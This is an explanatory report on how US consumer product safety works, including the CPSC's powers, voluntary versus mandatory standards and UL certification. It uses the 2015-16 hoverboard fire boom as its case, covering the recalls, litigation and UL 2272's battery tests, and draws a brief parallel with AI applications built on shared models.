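# Product safety standards after copycat booms: hoverboards, e-cigarettes, chargers and AI applications

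## Who decides that a consumer product is safe enough to sell?

A product safety standard is a written list of requirements and tests for one kind of product, such as a crib, a smoke alarm or a battery pack. In the United States, a maker can sell most consumer products without government approval. The maker judges whether the product is safe enough, and private organisations write most of the standards that anyone could use to check that judgement. A federal regulator acts mainly after the product is in people's homes.

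This arrangement comes under strain in a copycat boom, when sales rise rapidly and many small makers copy one product, often using the same parts. Hoverboards, the self-balancing scooters that began catching fire in 2015, came out of such a boom. E-cigarettes, phone chargers and power banks raised similar problems. The question now applies to software too, because many companies are quickly building applications on a few firms' AI models.

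### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

The regulator is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent federal agency that Congress created in 1972 through the Consumer Product Safety Act. It has up to five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Congressional Research Service report *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) puts the number of product types the agency covers at about 10,000, from cribs and lawn mowers to matchbooks. The Act applies to any "article, or component part thereof" for consumers to use at home, at school or in recreation, so it covers a battery pack as well as the device around it. Whether software can be an "article" is a separate legal question. The Act excludes tobacco, motor vehicles, firearms, food, drugs, medical devices and some other goods, most of which have their own regulators.

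Under pre-market approval, a maker may not sell a product until a regulator has authorised it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works this way with new drugs and has the same power over e-cigarettes.

The CPSC does not have the staff for anything similar. In fiscal year 2017 it had about 560 employees and $126 million, and the Congressional Research Service noted that it could not inspect all of the millions of products that firms make in the country or import. It depends instead on post-market monitoring, which means collecting reports after products on sale have hurt people and acting on them. Its main tool is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, a sample of injury reports from dozens of emergency rooms that staff use to estimate national totals. The agency also buys thousands of death certificates from the states.

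Section 15 of the Act also requires every manufacturer, distributor and retailer to "immediately inform the Commission" on learning that a product probably breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under the CPSC's *Duty To Report Questions*, firms have 24 hours to report after obtaining reportable information, though a firm that is truly uncertain may take a reasonable time to investigate. Firms that fail to report can face civil and criminal penalties. In 2026 the CPSC announced that Johnson Health Tech Trading had agreed to pay a civil penalty for failing to report immediately that one of its treadmills posed a fall hazard.

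Most of the agency's enforcement depends on whether a product is a "substantial product hazard". A product qualifies if it breaks a mandatory rule and so creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or if it has a defect that creates such a risk, given the pattern of the defect, the number of units on the market or the severity of the harm. A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a hammer, which is not defective merely because a bad swing can break a finger. Whether a product is defective depends partly on how useful it is, how obvious the risk is and who is likely to get hurt.

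When the Commission finds a substantial product hazard, it can order a firm to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair the product, replace it or refund the price. Americans call these measures a recall. The Commission must offer a hearing before issuing the order, and the firm can then go to federal court, so the agency seldom issues orders and negotiates instead. Its staff grade the hazard A, B or C according to how likely and how serious the injury is, and agree a plan with the company. A firm that wants to move faster can use the Fast Track programme, where it starts its recall almost immediately and staff make no preliminary finding of a hazard.

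Two recent recalls were made on different grounds. The CPSC's *Costway Recalls Convertible High Chairs* covers chairs that violated a mandatory standard, and Costway offered buyers a free replacement. The CPSC's *Designs Direct Recalls Cupcakes and Cashmere Brand Three-Light Floor Lamps* covers lamps that posed a risk of fire and burns. Buyers had to cut the lamp's cord and send in a photograph to get a refund. Federal law forbids anyone to sell a product after either kind of recall.

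Section 12 of the Act covers emergencies. It applies to an "imminently hazardous consumer product", which the U.S. Code defines as one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The CPSC has to sue in a federal district court, which can order anything from a public notice to seizure of the goods. During the case, the agency can order a halt to distribution without the usual hearing. The CPSC appears to have used section 12 rarely. The Congressional Research Service suggests this is because an imminent hazard is harder to prove in court than a substantial one, and the remedies are much the same.

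At the border, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can act before a product is sold. Under the U.S. Code's *Imported products* (2020), customs must refuse a product that fails a mandatory safety rule or arrives without a legally required certificate. The CPSC can also ask customs to refuse goods that pose a substantial product hazard. Under the same law, the owner pays to store and destroy refused goods. Imports get most of the agency's inspection effort because they have caused most of the safety problems. According to a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, four out of five recalls involved an imported product.

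It is unclear how much of this the CPSC can still do. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that former staff feared more than a year of cuts had left the agency weaker than ever. The Commission also lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for formal decisions, until two new commissioners joined; both had taken office by September 8, 2026. Acting chairman Peter Feldman disputes that the agency has declined, and in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) he called its enforcement results "unprecedented".

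### Voluntary and mandatory standards

A mandatory standard is a set of safety requirements that a product must meet by law before anyone can sell it. Between 1972 and 2018, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Consumer Product Safety Act. Most of them came before 1981, when Congress told the agency to defer to industry's own standards. Since then, the CPSC may generally write its own rule only if the industry standard would not adequately reduce the risk or if too few makers are likely to follow it.

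The procedure is also demanding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commission must compare costs with benefits, explain why it rejected the alternatives, and show that it chose the least burdensome requirement that would work. Anyone the rule affects can then challenge it in a federal appeals court. To ban a product, the Commission must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public. Congress can shorten this process by ordering a rule itself. It did so in 2008 for certain toys, other products for infants and toddlers, and all-terrain vehicles, after a year in which firms recalled millions of products, many of them toys from China.

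Voluntary standards are safety requirements that come from standards bodies and that no law directly requires manufacturers to meet. The best-known bodies in the United States include UL, ASTM International and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Trade groups, researchers and consumer advocates help draft the standards and try to reach consensus, which can take years. CPSC staff often take part but cannot dictate the result. In December 2016, for example, UL was proposing to give hoverboard makers 24 months to adopt revised requirements. Lee (2016), an electrical engineer at the CPSC, replied that this was too long and recommended a deadline of July 31, 2017, but could not impose it.

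The CPSC cannot take a firm to court simply for ignoring a voluntary standard. But it can treat failure to meet the standard as a sign of a defect, which gives some voluntary standards considerable force. Kaye (2018), then the agency's director of compliance, wrote to everyone who made, imported or sold hoverboards in the United States about UL 2272, the UL standard for their electrical systems. Kaye warned that the agency "may determine" that boards that failed the standard were a substantial product hazard, and that it might then seek to have them detained or seized at the border, or recalled if they were already in the country. An importer with a shipment on the way would probably see such a standard as almost compulsory. It is still not a rule, so if a firm refused to cooperate with a recall and insisted on a hearing, the Commission would have to prove the hazard and could not rely only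 on the lack of a certificate.

Section 15 also lets the Commission declare by rule that the presence or absence of some feature makes a product a substantial product hazard. Under the U.S. Code, the feature must be readily observable, voluntary standards must already address it, and those standards must have reduced injuries and been followed by most of the industry. These conditions suit a mature product that only a few manufacturers still make below standard. They are hard to meet during a copycat boom, because there is no record of compliance yet and a bad battery cell is hidden inside the case.

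### Certificates and factory inspections

A standard sets out what a product should be able to withstand. A certificate is a statement that a particular product meets the standard, so it matters who issues it. Under the U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling*, the maker itself certifies a product covered by a mandatory rule, based on a test of each product or a reasonable testing programme. For nearly all children's products, a laboratory that the CPSC accepts must do the testing. Other goods often need no certificate. According to the CPSC's *Retailers Product Safety and Your Responsibilities*, only certain products outside the children's category have mandatory rules.

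In the stronger sense of certification, an independent body tests a product and states that it meets a named standard. The product can then carry a safety mark, such as the UL Mark, which is the letters UL in a circle. The certifier need not belong to the organisation that wrote the standard. For hoverboards, Kaye accepted certification to UL 2272 from any body with the right accreditation.

A laboratory tests only samples, so its results apply to other units only if the factory keeps building them the same way. A maker could pass with good battery cells and later switch to cheaper ones. Certification based on laboratory tests alone therefore gives a buyer much less assurance than certification that includes factory inspections. For this reason UL Solutions, the company that owns the UL Mark, makes factory inspection a condition of using it. Its engineers visit the places where a maker builds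 and labels the product and compare what comes off the line with what the laboratory originally assessed, as the company explains to customers in *Follow-Up Services*. They also check the markings on components to see that the parts match the description on file. The visits are normally unannounced (UL Solutions, 2023). Their frequency can depend on the type of product, the volume of production and the customer's past compliance, according to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

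Even with inspections, a certificate is limited in scope. Robert Slone, chief scientist at UL Solutions, explained in the company's *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that it covers a specific version and use of a product at one point in time, and does not make the technology risk-free.

### UL and the Outline of Investigation

UL began in 1894 as part of a non-profit called the Underwriters Electrical Bureau. Three organisations now share the name, each with its own brand (UL, 2022). UL Research Institutes studies hazards and UL Standards & Engagement writes the standards; both are non-profits. UL Solutions is a business that sells testing, inspection and certification. The three are not fully separate, because UL Standards & Engagement controls most of the votes in UL Solutions, whose shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

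UL Solutions had revenue of about $3.1 billion in 2025. About 28% came from certification testing and 33% from ongoing certification services, which include factory inspections. The money comes largely from the companies whose products UL Solutions judges. This gives it a reason to keep its customers content, but also a reason to turn some away, because a mark that anyone can get is worth little to the companies that pay for it.

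Writing a full standard takes longer than a product boom takes to develop. In the meantime, UL can publish an Outline of Investigation, a set of criteria for certifying a product that has no full standard. UL's *Product Glossary* describes an Outline as a certification document that belongs to UL LLC, the organisation's commercial side, and does not go through the consensus process. Slone named fast revision as one of an Outline's big advantages. To turn an Outline into a standard, UL assembles a balanced technical committee, which edits the text, votes on it and seeks recognition from ANSI. NREL's *Underwriter Laboratories 2941*, a chart from the US government's renewable energy laboratory, shows these steps for a cybersecurity standard for solar equipment.

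UL 2272 also began as an Outline. It was still one in February 2016, when the CPSC urged makers, importers and retailers of hoverboards to comply with it, in a letter that UL (2016) quoted to building and safety officials. It had become a consensus standard by late November. In the months between, a federal agency was pressing a whole trade to follow criteria that belonged to one testing company and on which the trade had no vote. Given the fires, the agency seems to have had no other criteria to point to. UL 3115, UL's criteria for AI-based products, is currently an Outline too.

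### How an AI application is built

Like many gadgets, most AI applications depend on a component that one firm makes and many brands use. In a power bank it is the battery cell, and in an AI application it is the model. The app maker, the company that builds and sells the application, usually does not train its own model. It pays a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The app maker adds written instructions (for instance, to act as a maths tutor and keep to the school syllabus), often some data of its own, and a screen for the user. When the user types a question, the application sends it to the provider's computers with the instructions and any relevant data, then displays the answer. It does this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests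 to another. Some applications also let the model act, for example by sending an email or changing a file. A small team can build a simple version in days, and many applications can run on the same model. The provider may also update the model later while the application's name and screen stay the same.

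## What happened in the hoverboard boom of 2015 and 2016?

A hoverboard is a small platform with a wheel at each end, electric motors and a lithium-ion battery. The rider steers by shifting weight from foot to foot. Hoverboards were expensive and hard to buy in early 2015. By December, factories were shipping hundreds of thousands of them to the United States, and by late February 2016 several of the largest American retailers had stopped selling them.

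### Who invented the hoverboard

Two companies say they developed the hoverboard. One is Inventist, the firm of Shane Chen, an inventor who grew up in China and works near Portland, Oregon. According to Inventist's product page, *Hovertrax*, Chen invented the board in 2011, filed for patents in 2012 and put it on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in 2013. He received a US patent in 2014 and sold the board as the Hovertrax for about $1,000. "We only made maybe a few thousand," he said in an interview in the Taipei Times (2016).

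The other is Hangzhou Chic Intelligent Technology, or Chic, a Chinese company then best known for imitations of the Segway, an upright two-wheeled scooter. Chic says it had been working on a hoverboard since at least 2012. Chen suspects that its designers copied the idea from his Kickstarter video, though he calls this a guess. *How the Hoverboard Fad Blew Up* (Cendrowski, 2016), a Fortune magazine investigation, gives both accounts without settling the matter. Benjamin Bai, a lawyer who reviewed Chen's patent for the magazine, found little detail in it about how the board works inside, so Chic might not have infringed it even if it copied the idea.

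Chen already knew that a lawsuit might achieve little. Dozens of Chinese companies had copied his earlier electric unicycle, and he says a judge there advised him to settle because the copycat would just set up a new business. In September 2015 he went to Hangzhou to talk to Chic. He says Chic offered to buy his patent and pay a 5% royalty, but the talks broke down. Chen told Brynelson (2018) that his firm's only option was to license the board to a larger toy company. In November 2015 the scooter maker Razor bought exclusive rights to the patent and almost immediately sued Swagway, one of the bigger American importers.

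In 2016 Razor and Chen also brought a case against 28 companies, including Chic, at the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe a patent. According to the Commission's *Certain Motorized Self-Balancing Vehicles* (2019), sixteen of the 28 were in default because they never responded. The Commission ended the case in July 2017, more than a year after the boom was over, without finding a violation. Its judge had concluded that the boards of the companies that fought the case did not infringe the patent, and that Razor and Chen had not shown that their own product used it.

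### How the factories switched

John Soibatian saw a prototype of Chic's board on a trip to Hangzhou in 2014 and sold the board in the United States as the IO Hawk for up to $1,800. The craze began in May 2015, when the actor Jamie Foxx rode a board onto *The Tonight Show*. Justin Bieber, the rapper Wiz Khalifa and other celebrities then posted videos of themselves on boards. It is unclear how they got the boards, but Joseph Bernstein, who reported on the factories for BuzzFeed, suggested in The World's *Where did all those hoverboards come from?* that distributors had probably supplied some.

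Unlicensed factories began copying Chic's hoverboard as soon as the company showed it at the Canton Fair, China's biggest trade show. Firms that had been making LED screens or iPhone cases switched to hoverboards in days. By the summer of 2015 more than 1,000 factories were making them, according to Cendrowski, and some estimates were as high as 10,000. There was no official count, and Inventist puts the number of illegal copiers at just over 600 by the end of the year.

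BuzzFeed's *How to Make Millions of Hoverboards Almost Overnight* explains how factories could start making hoverboards so quickly. Gaoke Times, a factory in Shenzhen that had made telephones, DVD players and tablets, started on hoverboards in the spring because its tablet customers asked for them. By October, 60 of its workers were building 600 boards a day. Another firm, Cool Fly, had opened in June with a dozen local employees. A nearby market stocked almost every part except the motorised wheels and the mouldings. Parts and labour cost Cool Fly between $125 and $140 a board, and it made a profit of about $16 on each. It sold mostly to other hoverboard factories, and also directly to Swagway.

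As a result, boards with different names were often much the same inside. CPSC engineers later sampled boards from ports and shops, and Lee (2016) described their electrical systems as markedly similar, with almost no temperature sensing in the battery packs. In the boards that had burned, one failing cell seemed to have set off all the others. Most factories would fit better batteries if a customer paid for them, but a distributor competing at $300 a board had little reason to ask for them.

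Chic could not meet demand itself, so it tried to control the copying by licensing 30 other factories. It gave them detailed blueprints, and they agreed to follow its safety and quality standards. Ying Jiawei, Chic's chief executive, told Cendrowski that "only a few follow our rules". Many factories, with or without a licence, saved money by using cheaper batteries that could catch fire, so buyers could not rely on a Chic licence as evidence that a board was safe. Chic also filed about 100 lawsuits in China against copyists, but this did not stop them.

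Cendrowski reported that 40,000 hoverboards a day were entering the United States by the end of 2015. Quartz cited an estimate that 400,000 left Shenzhen for all countries in October, or about 13,000 a day. Both figures can be right only if shipments rose steeply before Christmas or other cities supplied many of the boards, so 40,000 a day was probably a peak.

### Fires, seizures and bans

Some of the first reported fires were in London. In October 2015 a charging hoverboard started a fire in a house in Morden, south London, and two men escaped through a first-floor window, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Avoid Christmas hoverboard horror* (2015). The BBC's *Trading Standards officers seize 15,000 unsafe hoverboards* reported that the brigade attributed at least three house fires in ten days that month to hoverboards.

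British officials started checking imports on October 15. By December 3 they had examined more than 17,000 boards and detained more than 15,000 of them, or 88%, as unsafe. National Trading Standards' *Thousands of unsafe 'hoverboards' detained over past seven weeks* lists faults in plugs, cables, chargers, batteries and the switch that should stop a full battery from charging. Officers sent samples to laboratories, which were soon full, and detained other boards because they had the same or very similar features. National Trading Standards' *32,000 hoverboards now assessed as unsafe at our ports and borders* later put the number stopped at more than 38,800. Many of the boards had plugs without fuses, and Britain's existing plug standard probably made it easier for officers to act before a hoverboard standard existed.

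In the United States, private gatekeepers acted first. A gatekeeper is a party other than the maker that can stop a product reaching users, such as a retailer or an airline. On December 10, 2015, Delta, American and United announced that they would not carry hoverboards in any luggage (Associated Press, *Airlines say hoverboards are fire danger and ban them*, 2015). JetBlue had already banned them. Delta said that makers did not consistently state the size or power of their batteries, and some batteries exceeded the government limit of 160 watt-hours (Fortune, 2015). Airlines could refuse all hoverboards because this information was missing, without proving that any particular board was dangerous. The online retailer Overstock stopped selling hoverboards the same day (WGBH, *Hoverboards Put On No Fly List As Airlines Cite Fire Concerns*, 2015).

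Amazon followed on December 11, stopping all hoverboard sales worldwide. *Fox, et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Clay, 2019), a federal appeals court opinion, describes its reasons. An internal investigation begun in November had found at least 17 complaints of fires or explosions in the United States involving boards bought on Amazon's site. The company's product safety manager worried that the whole category was "bad", and removed his own hoverboard from his home. When it stopped sales, Amazon knew that its customers had bought about 250,000 boards in the previous 30 days, that about a quarter of those were still on their way, and that most would probably stay in their boxes until Christmas. It scheduled staff to work on December 26 to watch for reports of fires.

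*Amazon Is Cracking Down on Unsafe Hoverboards* (Snyder, 2015) reported that Amazon also demanded, in a notice to its sellers, documents showing compliance with "applicable safety standards". The standards it named included UN 38.3, the United Nations transport test for lithium batteries, and UL 1642, a UL standard for battery cells, but no standard yet covered the whole board.

On December 15, 2015, the CPSC was still looking for the cause of the fires, and its chairman, Elliot Kaye, confirmed that no safety standard for hoverboards existed. Kaye (2015), in *Statement from the U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, advised buyers to look for the mark of a national testing laboratory, but warned that it could be counterfeit. Five weeks later, Kaye (2016), in *Statement from U.S. CPSC Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, told consumers that a UL mark on a hoverboard was "at best misleading" and possibly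 a sign of a fake. By then UL had announced that it certified only some parts, such as battery packs, and not hoverboards themselves. Buyers who followed the CPSC's earlier advice could have been reassured by a false mark.

Kaye also praised Amazon for offering refunds and asked other sellers to do the same, though he could not yet order them to. On the same day, the CPSC named about a dozen brands and sellers under investigation in its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Statement Regarding Hoverboards* (2016) and said it had reached no conclusion about any of them.

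American customs officers were already seizing boards, often on trademark grounds, when there was still no hoverboard standard. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Record Amount Of Counterfeit Hoverboards Seized* describes more than 16,000 boards in Chicago with unauthorised batteries and fake trademark logos. Officers there still had more than 42,000 boxes to process, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Fake hoverboards seized by customs officers* (2016). Quartz later reported that some of the Chicago boards carried false UL certification.

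### The letter of February 18, 2016

UL published UL 2272 on January 29, 2016. No board bought before that date complies with it, according to the CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert*. Three weeks later, Robert Howell, the CPSC's acting director of compliance, wrote to every manufacturer, importer and retailer of hoverboards. The agency had received reports of 52 fires in 24 states between December 1 and February 17. The fires had caused more than $2 million in property damage and destroyed two homes and a car. Howell (2016) urged the companies to comply with UL 2272 and the UN transport test.

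UL 2272 was voluntary, so Howell relied on the agency's section 15 power over defective products. He said that his staff considered boards that did not meet the standards "to be defective", and that such boards might present a substantial product hazard. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, noted that this wording was taken deliberately from the Act.

Once staff treated non-compliance as a defect, the agency could use its ordinary powers. Howell warned that staff might seek to have boards detained or seized at the border, and might seek a recall of those already in the country. He also raised section 12, an emergency power that the CPSC seldom uses, and reminded firms of their duty to report. A shop with uncertified boards in stock now had a federal official's written opinion that they were probably defective, and would have found it hard to claim it did not know.

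No hoverboard had passed UL's tests when Howell sent his letter. UL (2016) announced that the first certificate went to a board by Ninebot, the Chinese owner of Segway, on May 10. For nearly twelve weeks, then, no firm could show a UL certificate for the standard that Howell had told it to meet. He had asked for compliance, not a certificate, so a maker could in theory have sold a compliant board, but it would have had trouble proving compliance to a customs officer or a retailer. In practice the letter worked much like a temporary ban, though the CPSC had not gone through the procedure that a ban requires.

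Lawyers objected to this. Laurenza, a product safety lawyer, wrote that using a new voluntary standard as the de facto test of a defect, even for products already on the market, raised "extremely troubling legal questions". The objection is partly valid, because a factory that built a board in October 2015 could not have followed criteria that UL wrote the following January, and the commissioners had not voted on the staff's view. But a battery pack without temperature sensing was dangerous regardless of when it was built, and CPSC engineers had found the same omission in almost every board they sampled. That seems a fair reason to treat the boards as a class while they were causing house fires, but a weaker one for treating every departure from UL 2272 as a defect. The CPSC used the softer "may determine" in the 2018 letter that replaced Howell's.

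Toys "R" Us and Target stopped selling hoverboards within days, without waiting for a court ruling, and Amazon did so on February 23, as Consumerist's *Hoverboards Vanish From Amazon… Again* (2016) reported. It was Amazon's second withdrawal, so some boards had evidently returned to the site after December.

Manufacturers had felt the effects well before the letter. Cendrowski reported that the number of factories making boards around Shenzhen fell from more than 1,000 to a couple of hundred after mid-December. Jerry Feng, whose company had made up to 2,000 unlicensed boards a day, estimated that it lost half its revenue after Amazon's announcement. He laid off 400 of his 500 workers and moved to making drones under licence, partly because Razor had started suing over the patent. Demand would have dropped after Christmas anyway, so not all of the collapse was due to Amazon. Quartz found Chinese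 sellers whose stock was stuck in American warehouses or at customs and whose money was in accounts that Amazon had frozen.

### The recall of July 2016

On July 6, 2016, the CPSC and ten firms announced the recall of about 501,000 hoverboards. The CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) cites at least 99 reports of battery packs overheating, smoking, catching fire or exploding, some involving burns or property damage. The firms offered different remedies.

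| Firm | Brand | Units | Remedy announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swagway | Swagway X1 | 267,000 | Repair |
| Keenford | iMoto | 84,000 | Refund, store credit or replacement |
| Hoverboard LLC | Powerboard | 70,000 | Replacement |
| Razor USA | Hovertrax | 28,000 | Replacement |
| Hype Wireless | Hype Roam | 25,000 | Replacement |
| Digital Gadgets | Hover-Way | 16,000 | Refund |
| PTX Performance Products | Airwalk | 4,900 | Replacement |
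| Overstock.com | All boards it sold | 4,300 | Refund |
| Boscov's | Orbit | 1,300 | Refund |
| Yuka Clothing | Wheeli and others | 800 | Refund |

The recall included Razor's Hovertrax, even though Razor had the rights to Chen's patent and Cendrowski had reported in March that no fire had been linked to Chen's boards. Some of the recalled boards were on sale until May 2016, three months after Howell's letter.

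The recall covered only part of the market. At Cendrowski's figure of 40,000 boards a day, 501,000 units is less than two weeks of imports. Only three of the ten recalling firms, Swagway, Keenford and Digital Gadgets, were among the companies the CPSC said in January it was investigating, and most of the others on that list do not appear in the July recall. To reach sellers abroad, the CPSC asked the Chinese company Alibaba to require test certificates for hoverboards that other firms listed on its marketplaces, and Alibaba agreed.

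Swagway, which had sold more than half of the recalled boards, survived. It had 42 incident reports, 16 of them involving injuries or severe property damage. By June, Swagway's *SWAGTRON to launch world's first UL2272 approved hoverboard* (2016) had already announced a successor with UL 2272 approval. Owners could choose between a repair and a credit towards one of the new boards, according to the CPSC's *Swagway Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). The credit helped owners and also brought Swagway customers for its next product.

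Hoverboard LLC, of Arizona, sold Powerboards online and at 35 mall kiosks. After 27 reports of overheating, sparking or smoking, it promised replacements for 70,000 boards. The company has since gone out of business, so the CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) now lists no remedy, and owners can only stop using the boards.

Some owners had no firm to turn to for compensation. Megan Fox, of Tennessee, bought a hoverboard on Amazon for $274.79 on November 3, 2015. The product page advertised an "original Samsung advanced battery pack". On January 9, 2016, the battery started a fire that destroyed the family's house, and two of the children escaped by jumping from second-floor windows. The maker remains unknown. The seller, W2M Trading, appeared on the receipt only as "-DEAL-" and did not defend the case. The family won a default judgment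 against it, but Clay noted that it appeared unable to pay.

That left the family with Amazon, which it argued was a seller under Tennessee's product liability law. The appeals court disagreed in 2019, because Amazon had not chosen to offer the board, set its price or written its description. But it let the family pursue another claim. On December 12, 2015, the day after stopping sales, Amazon had emailed buyers about "news reports of safety issues" with lithium-ion batteries. The email offered safety tips and a link for returns, but did not mention fire, explosions or the halt in sales. The court held that Amazon had taken on a duty to warn by sending the email, and that a jury could decide whether it had carried out that duty carelessly. On this reasoning, Amazon might have owed the family nothing if it had sent no warning.

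## What does the hoverboard standard test, and did it stop the fires?

To certify a hoverboard to UL 2272, a laboratory overcharges, short-circuits, crushes, drops and soaks sample boards to see whether any catch fire or become dangerous in another way. The standard probably made new boards safer. But fires continued after 2016, and the available figures are too rough to show how many the standard prevented.

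### Thermal runaway

These fires are caused by thermal runaway, in which a battery cell heats itself faster than it can cool. A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a thin plastic separator between them, all soaked in a liquid called the electrolyte. If the electrodes touch, the cell short-circuits internally and its stored energy turns into heat. The heat boils and ignites the electrolyte, which is flammable, unlike the water-based liquid in older rechargeable batteries. The pressure bursts the cell's case, and burning gas and debris shoot out. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products and Electrical Systems* (2026), the agency's proposal to make UL 2272 mandatory, cites US Navy tests in which cells burned at more than 1,000°C, hot enough to set off the neighbouring cells, which are packed close together in a hoverboard.

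For safety, a cell's voltage should typically stay between 2.5 and 4.2 volts, and its surface should stay between 0°C and 45°C while it charges. Charging the cell above the upper voltage limit damages its electrodes and can make it overheat. Draining it below the lower limit also damages the electrodes, but the cell may not overheat until someone next charges the board.

A well-designed board has a protection circuit, also called a battery management system, to keep the cells within these limits. The circuit measures voltage, current and temperature and disconnects the battery when any of them goes out of range. In a board without one, or with a poor one, nothing stops the overcharging. The wrong charger can cause the same trouble by supplying too much voltage or current, or by connecting positive to negative.

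A badly made cell is harder to guard against. Dirt inside the cell, a torn electrode or a misaligned separator can cause a short circuit even when the voltage and temperature are normal. Disconnecting the battery does not help because the short circuit is inside the cell. The CPSC says that a protection circuit cannot stop a fire that starts this way.

### The electrical tests

To pass UL 2272, a board must go through the tests without an explosion, a fire, a ruptured battery, leaking electrolyte or a risk of electric shock, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Addressing the Risk of Electrical Shock and Fire from E-Mobility Devices*. UL (2017) described the tests in a white paper for manufacturers and retailers. Guangdong UTL's *Test Report* (2023) gives the procedures in more detail. The Chinese laboratory tested an electric unicycle under the 2019 text of the standard, which covers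 unicycles and electric scooters as well as hoverboards.

In several of the electrical tests, the laboratory first disables one protective part, such as a fuse, to create a "single fault". Parts that have already proved reliable in separate testing can stay in the circuit. In effect, a maker needs either a proven safety part or a backup for an unproven one. A board that relies on one untested cut-off switch might work in a shop and still fail these tests.

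In the overcharge test, the laboratory drains the battery and then charges it at the highest rate the maker allows, once with everything working and once with a fault in the charging circuit. It tries to push the voltage to 110% of the maker's maximum, a figure that UL Standards & Engagement's *E-scooter Hazard Sheet* (2025) also gives. For a battery that is full at 42 volts, that is 46.2 volts. The test ends two hours after temperatures settle, or earlier if the board catches fire. If a protective part cuts the current, the laboratory repeats the test at 90% of the level that triggered it. Otherwise a board could pass with a cut-off that stops very high currents but lets slightly lower ones through for hours.

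For the short-circuit test, the laboratory fully charges the battery, disables a protective part and connects the positive and negative terminals with almost no resistance (at most 0.02 ohms). A large current flows, and the remaining protection has to interrupt it before the cells overheat. Testers watch the battery until it cools or for up to three hours. Here too they repeat the test just below the cut-off level.

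The over-discharge test drains the battery at its maximum current, with a fault in the part of the circuit that should stop the drain. It ends when the battery is almost at zero volts or another protective part stops the discharge. The cells are not supposed to fall below the minimum voltage their maker specifies.

The imbalanced-charging test checks whether a battery pack overcharges a cell that starts fuller than the others. Cells wired in series receive the same charging current, so the fuller cell reaches its voltage limit first. The laboratory empties every cell except one, or one group, which it leaves about half full, then charges the pack normally and measures whether the half-full cell exceeds its voltage limit. A circuit that measures only the pack's total voltage could miss the overcharge.

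In the temperature test, the laboratory puts the board in a chamber at the highest temperature at which the maker allows charging, charges it fully, runs it down under the heaviest expected load, and repeats the cycle. The cells have to stay within their limits throughout. Many boards from the 2015 boom would probably have struggled with this test, since their battery packs had almost no temperature sensing.

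### Drops, weight and water

For the drop test, the laboratory drops a fully charged board three times from one metre onto concrete. If the board has a plastic case, it is first chilled for at least three hours at 0°C or below, because cold plastic cracks more easily. Testers then push a thin metal rod and a jointed artificial finger into any gaps to see whether a user could touch dangerous parts.

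In the crush test, two flat plates, each about 10 by 25 centimetres, press on the foot supports for at least a minute. Their total force is twice the weight of the heaviest rider the maker allows, so a board rated for 100 kilograms has to bear 200.

In the water test, the laboratory sprays the board from all directions to imitate splashing, then stands it for five minutes in salt water up to the level of the rider's feet to imitate riding into a deep puddle. The laboratory waits at least 48 hours after each part, because water inside a battery may take time to cause a short circuit.

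After most of these tests, the laboratory charges and discharges any board that still works and watches it again, usually for an hour. It also vibrates boards for hours, rapidly changes the temperature between 60°C and −20°C, jams the motor and checks whether the plastic case resists flames.

### Why the whole board is tested

Makers could get parts certified before 2016. UL had published a standard for the battery packs of light electric vehicles in December 2013, and it already had one for individual cells. However, parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. A battery with ten cells in series is fully charged at 42 volts, while a charger built for thirteen cells would supply almost 55. Both could pass certification, but using them together could overcharge the battery unless a protection circuit stopped the charging.

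UL 2272 covers the battery, charger, wiring and motors as one system. A certified battery pack or charger therefore does not make a hoverboard compliant, as the CPSC told buyers in its 2018 safety alert. UL began putting a holographic mark on devices certified to the new standard to make the mark harder to fake.

### What the tests leave out

UL 2272 covers only electrical and fire hazards. The scope statement in UL's *Electrical Systems for Personal E-Mobility Devices* (2026) excludes a device's performance, its reliability and "physical hazards", so a board that throws its rider can still comply.

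The standard also protects less well against badly made cells than against bad circuits. None of the tests described in UL's white paper starts with a deliberately defective cell. The laboratory can evaluate the cells' design and check that the protection works, but it tests only a few samples, which are unlikely to include a defect found in one cell out of many thousands. UL wrote that the safety of lithium-ion cells depends mainly on their design and on quality control in the factory.

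The CPSC's records give a rough idea of how often battery incidents occur in the situations that the standard tests. They include 227 incidents from 2019 to 2023 involving hoverboards, electric bikes, electric scooters and similar vehicles. In 120 of them, or 53%, the battery was charging, the situation that the overcharge and imbalance tests address. In one case, an owner plugged in a 19-month-old hoverboard to charge in the garage, and about a week later it caught fire and ignited a mattress. But 23 incidents involved vehicles that were stored or standing unused, and these killed four people and injured 36. Cell defects seem likely to have caused many of these fires, although damage from earlier charging could explain some. Another 17 incidents involved replacement batteries or chargers that the owner had bought separately. The laboratory does not test a board with chargers its owner may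 buy later.

UL has revised the standard several times. The April 2024 edition requires battery cases that are hard for users to open, to discourage them from repairing the batteries themselves. It also tightened the rules on matching chargers to batteries and requires a test of charging, hard riding and recharging with little rest in between. The CPSC's staff still judged that edition inadequate. Among other changes, they want a test with the charger's positive and negative connections reversed.

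### Reported fires from 2015 to 2018

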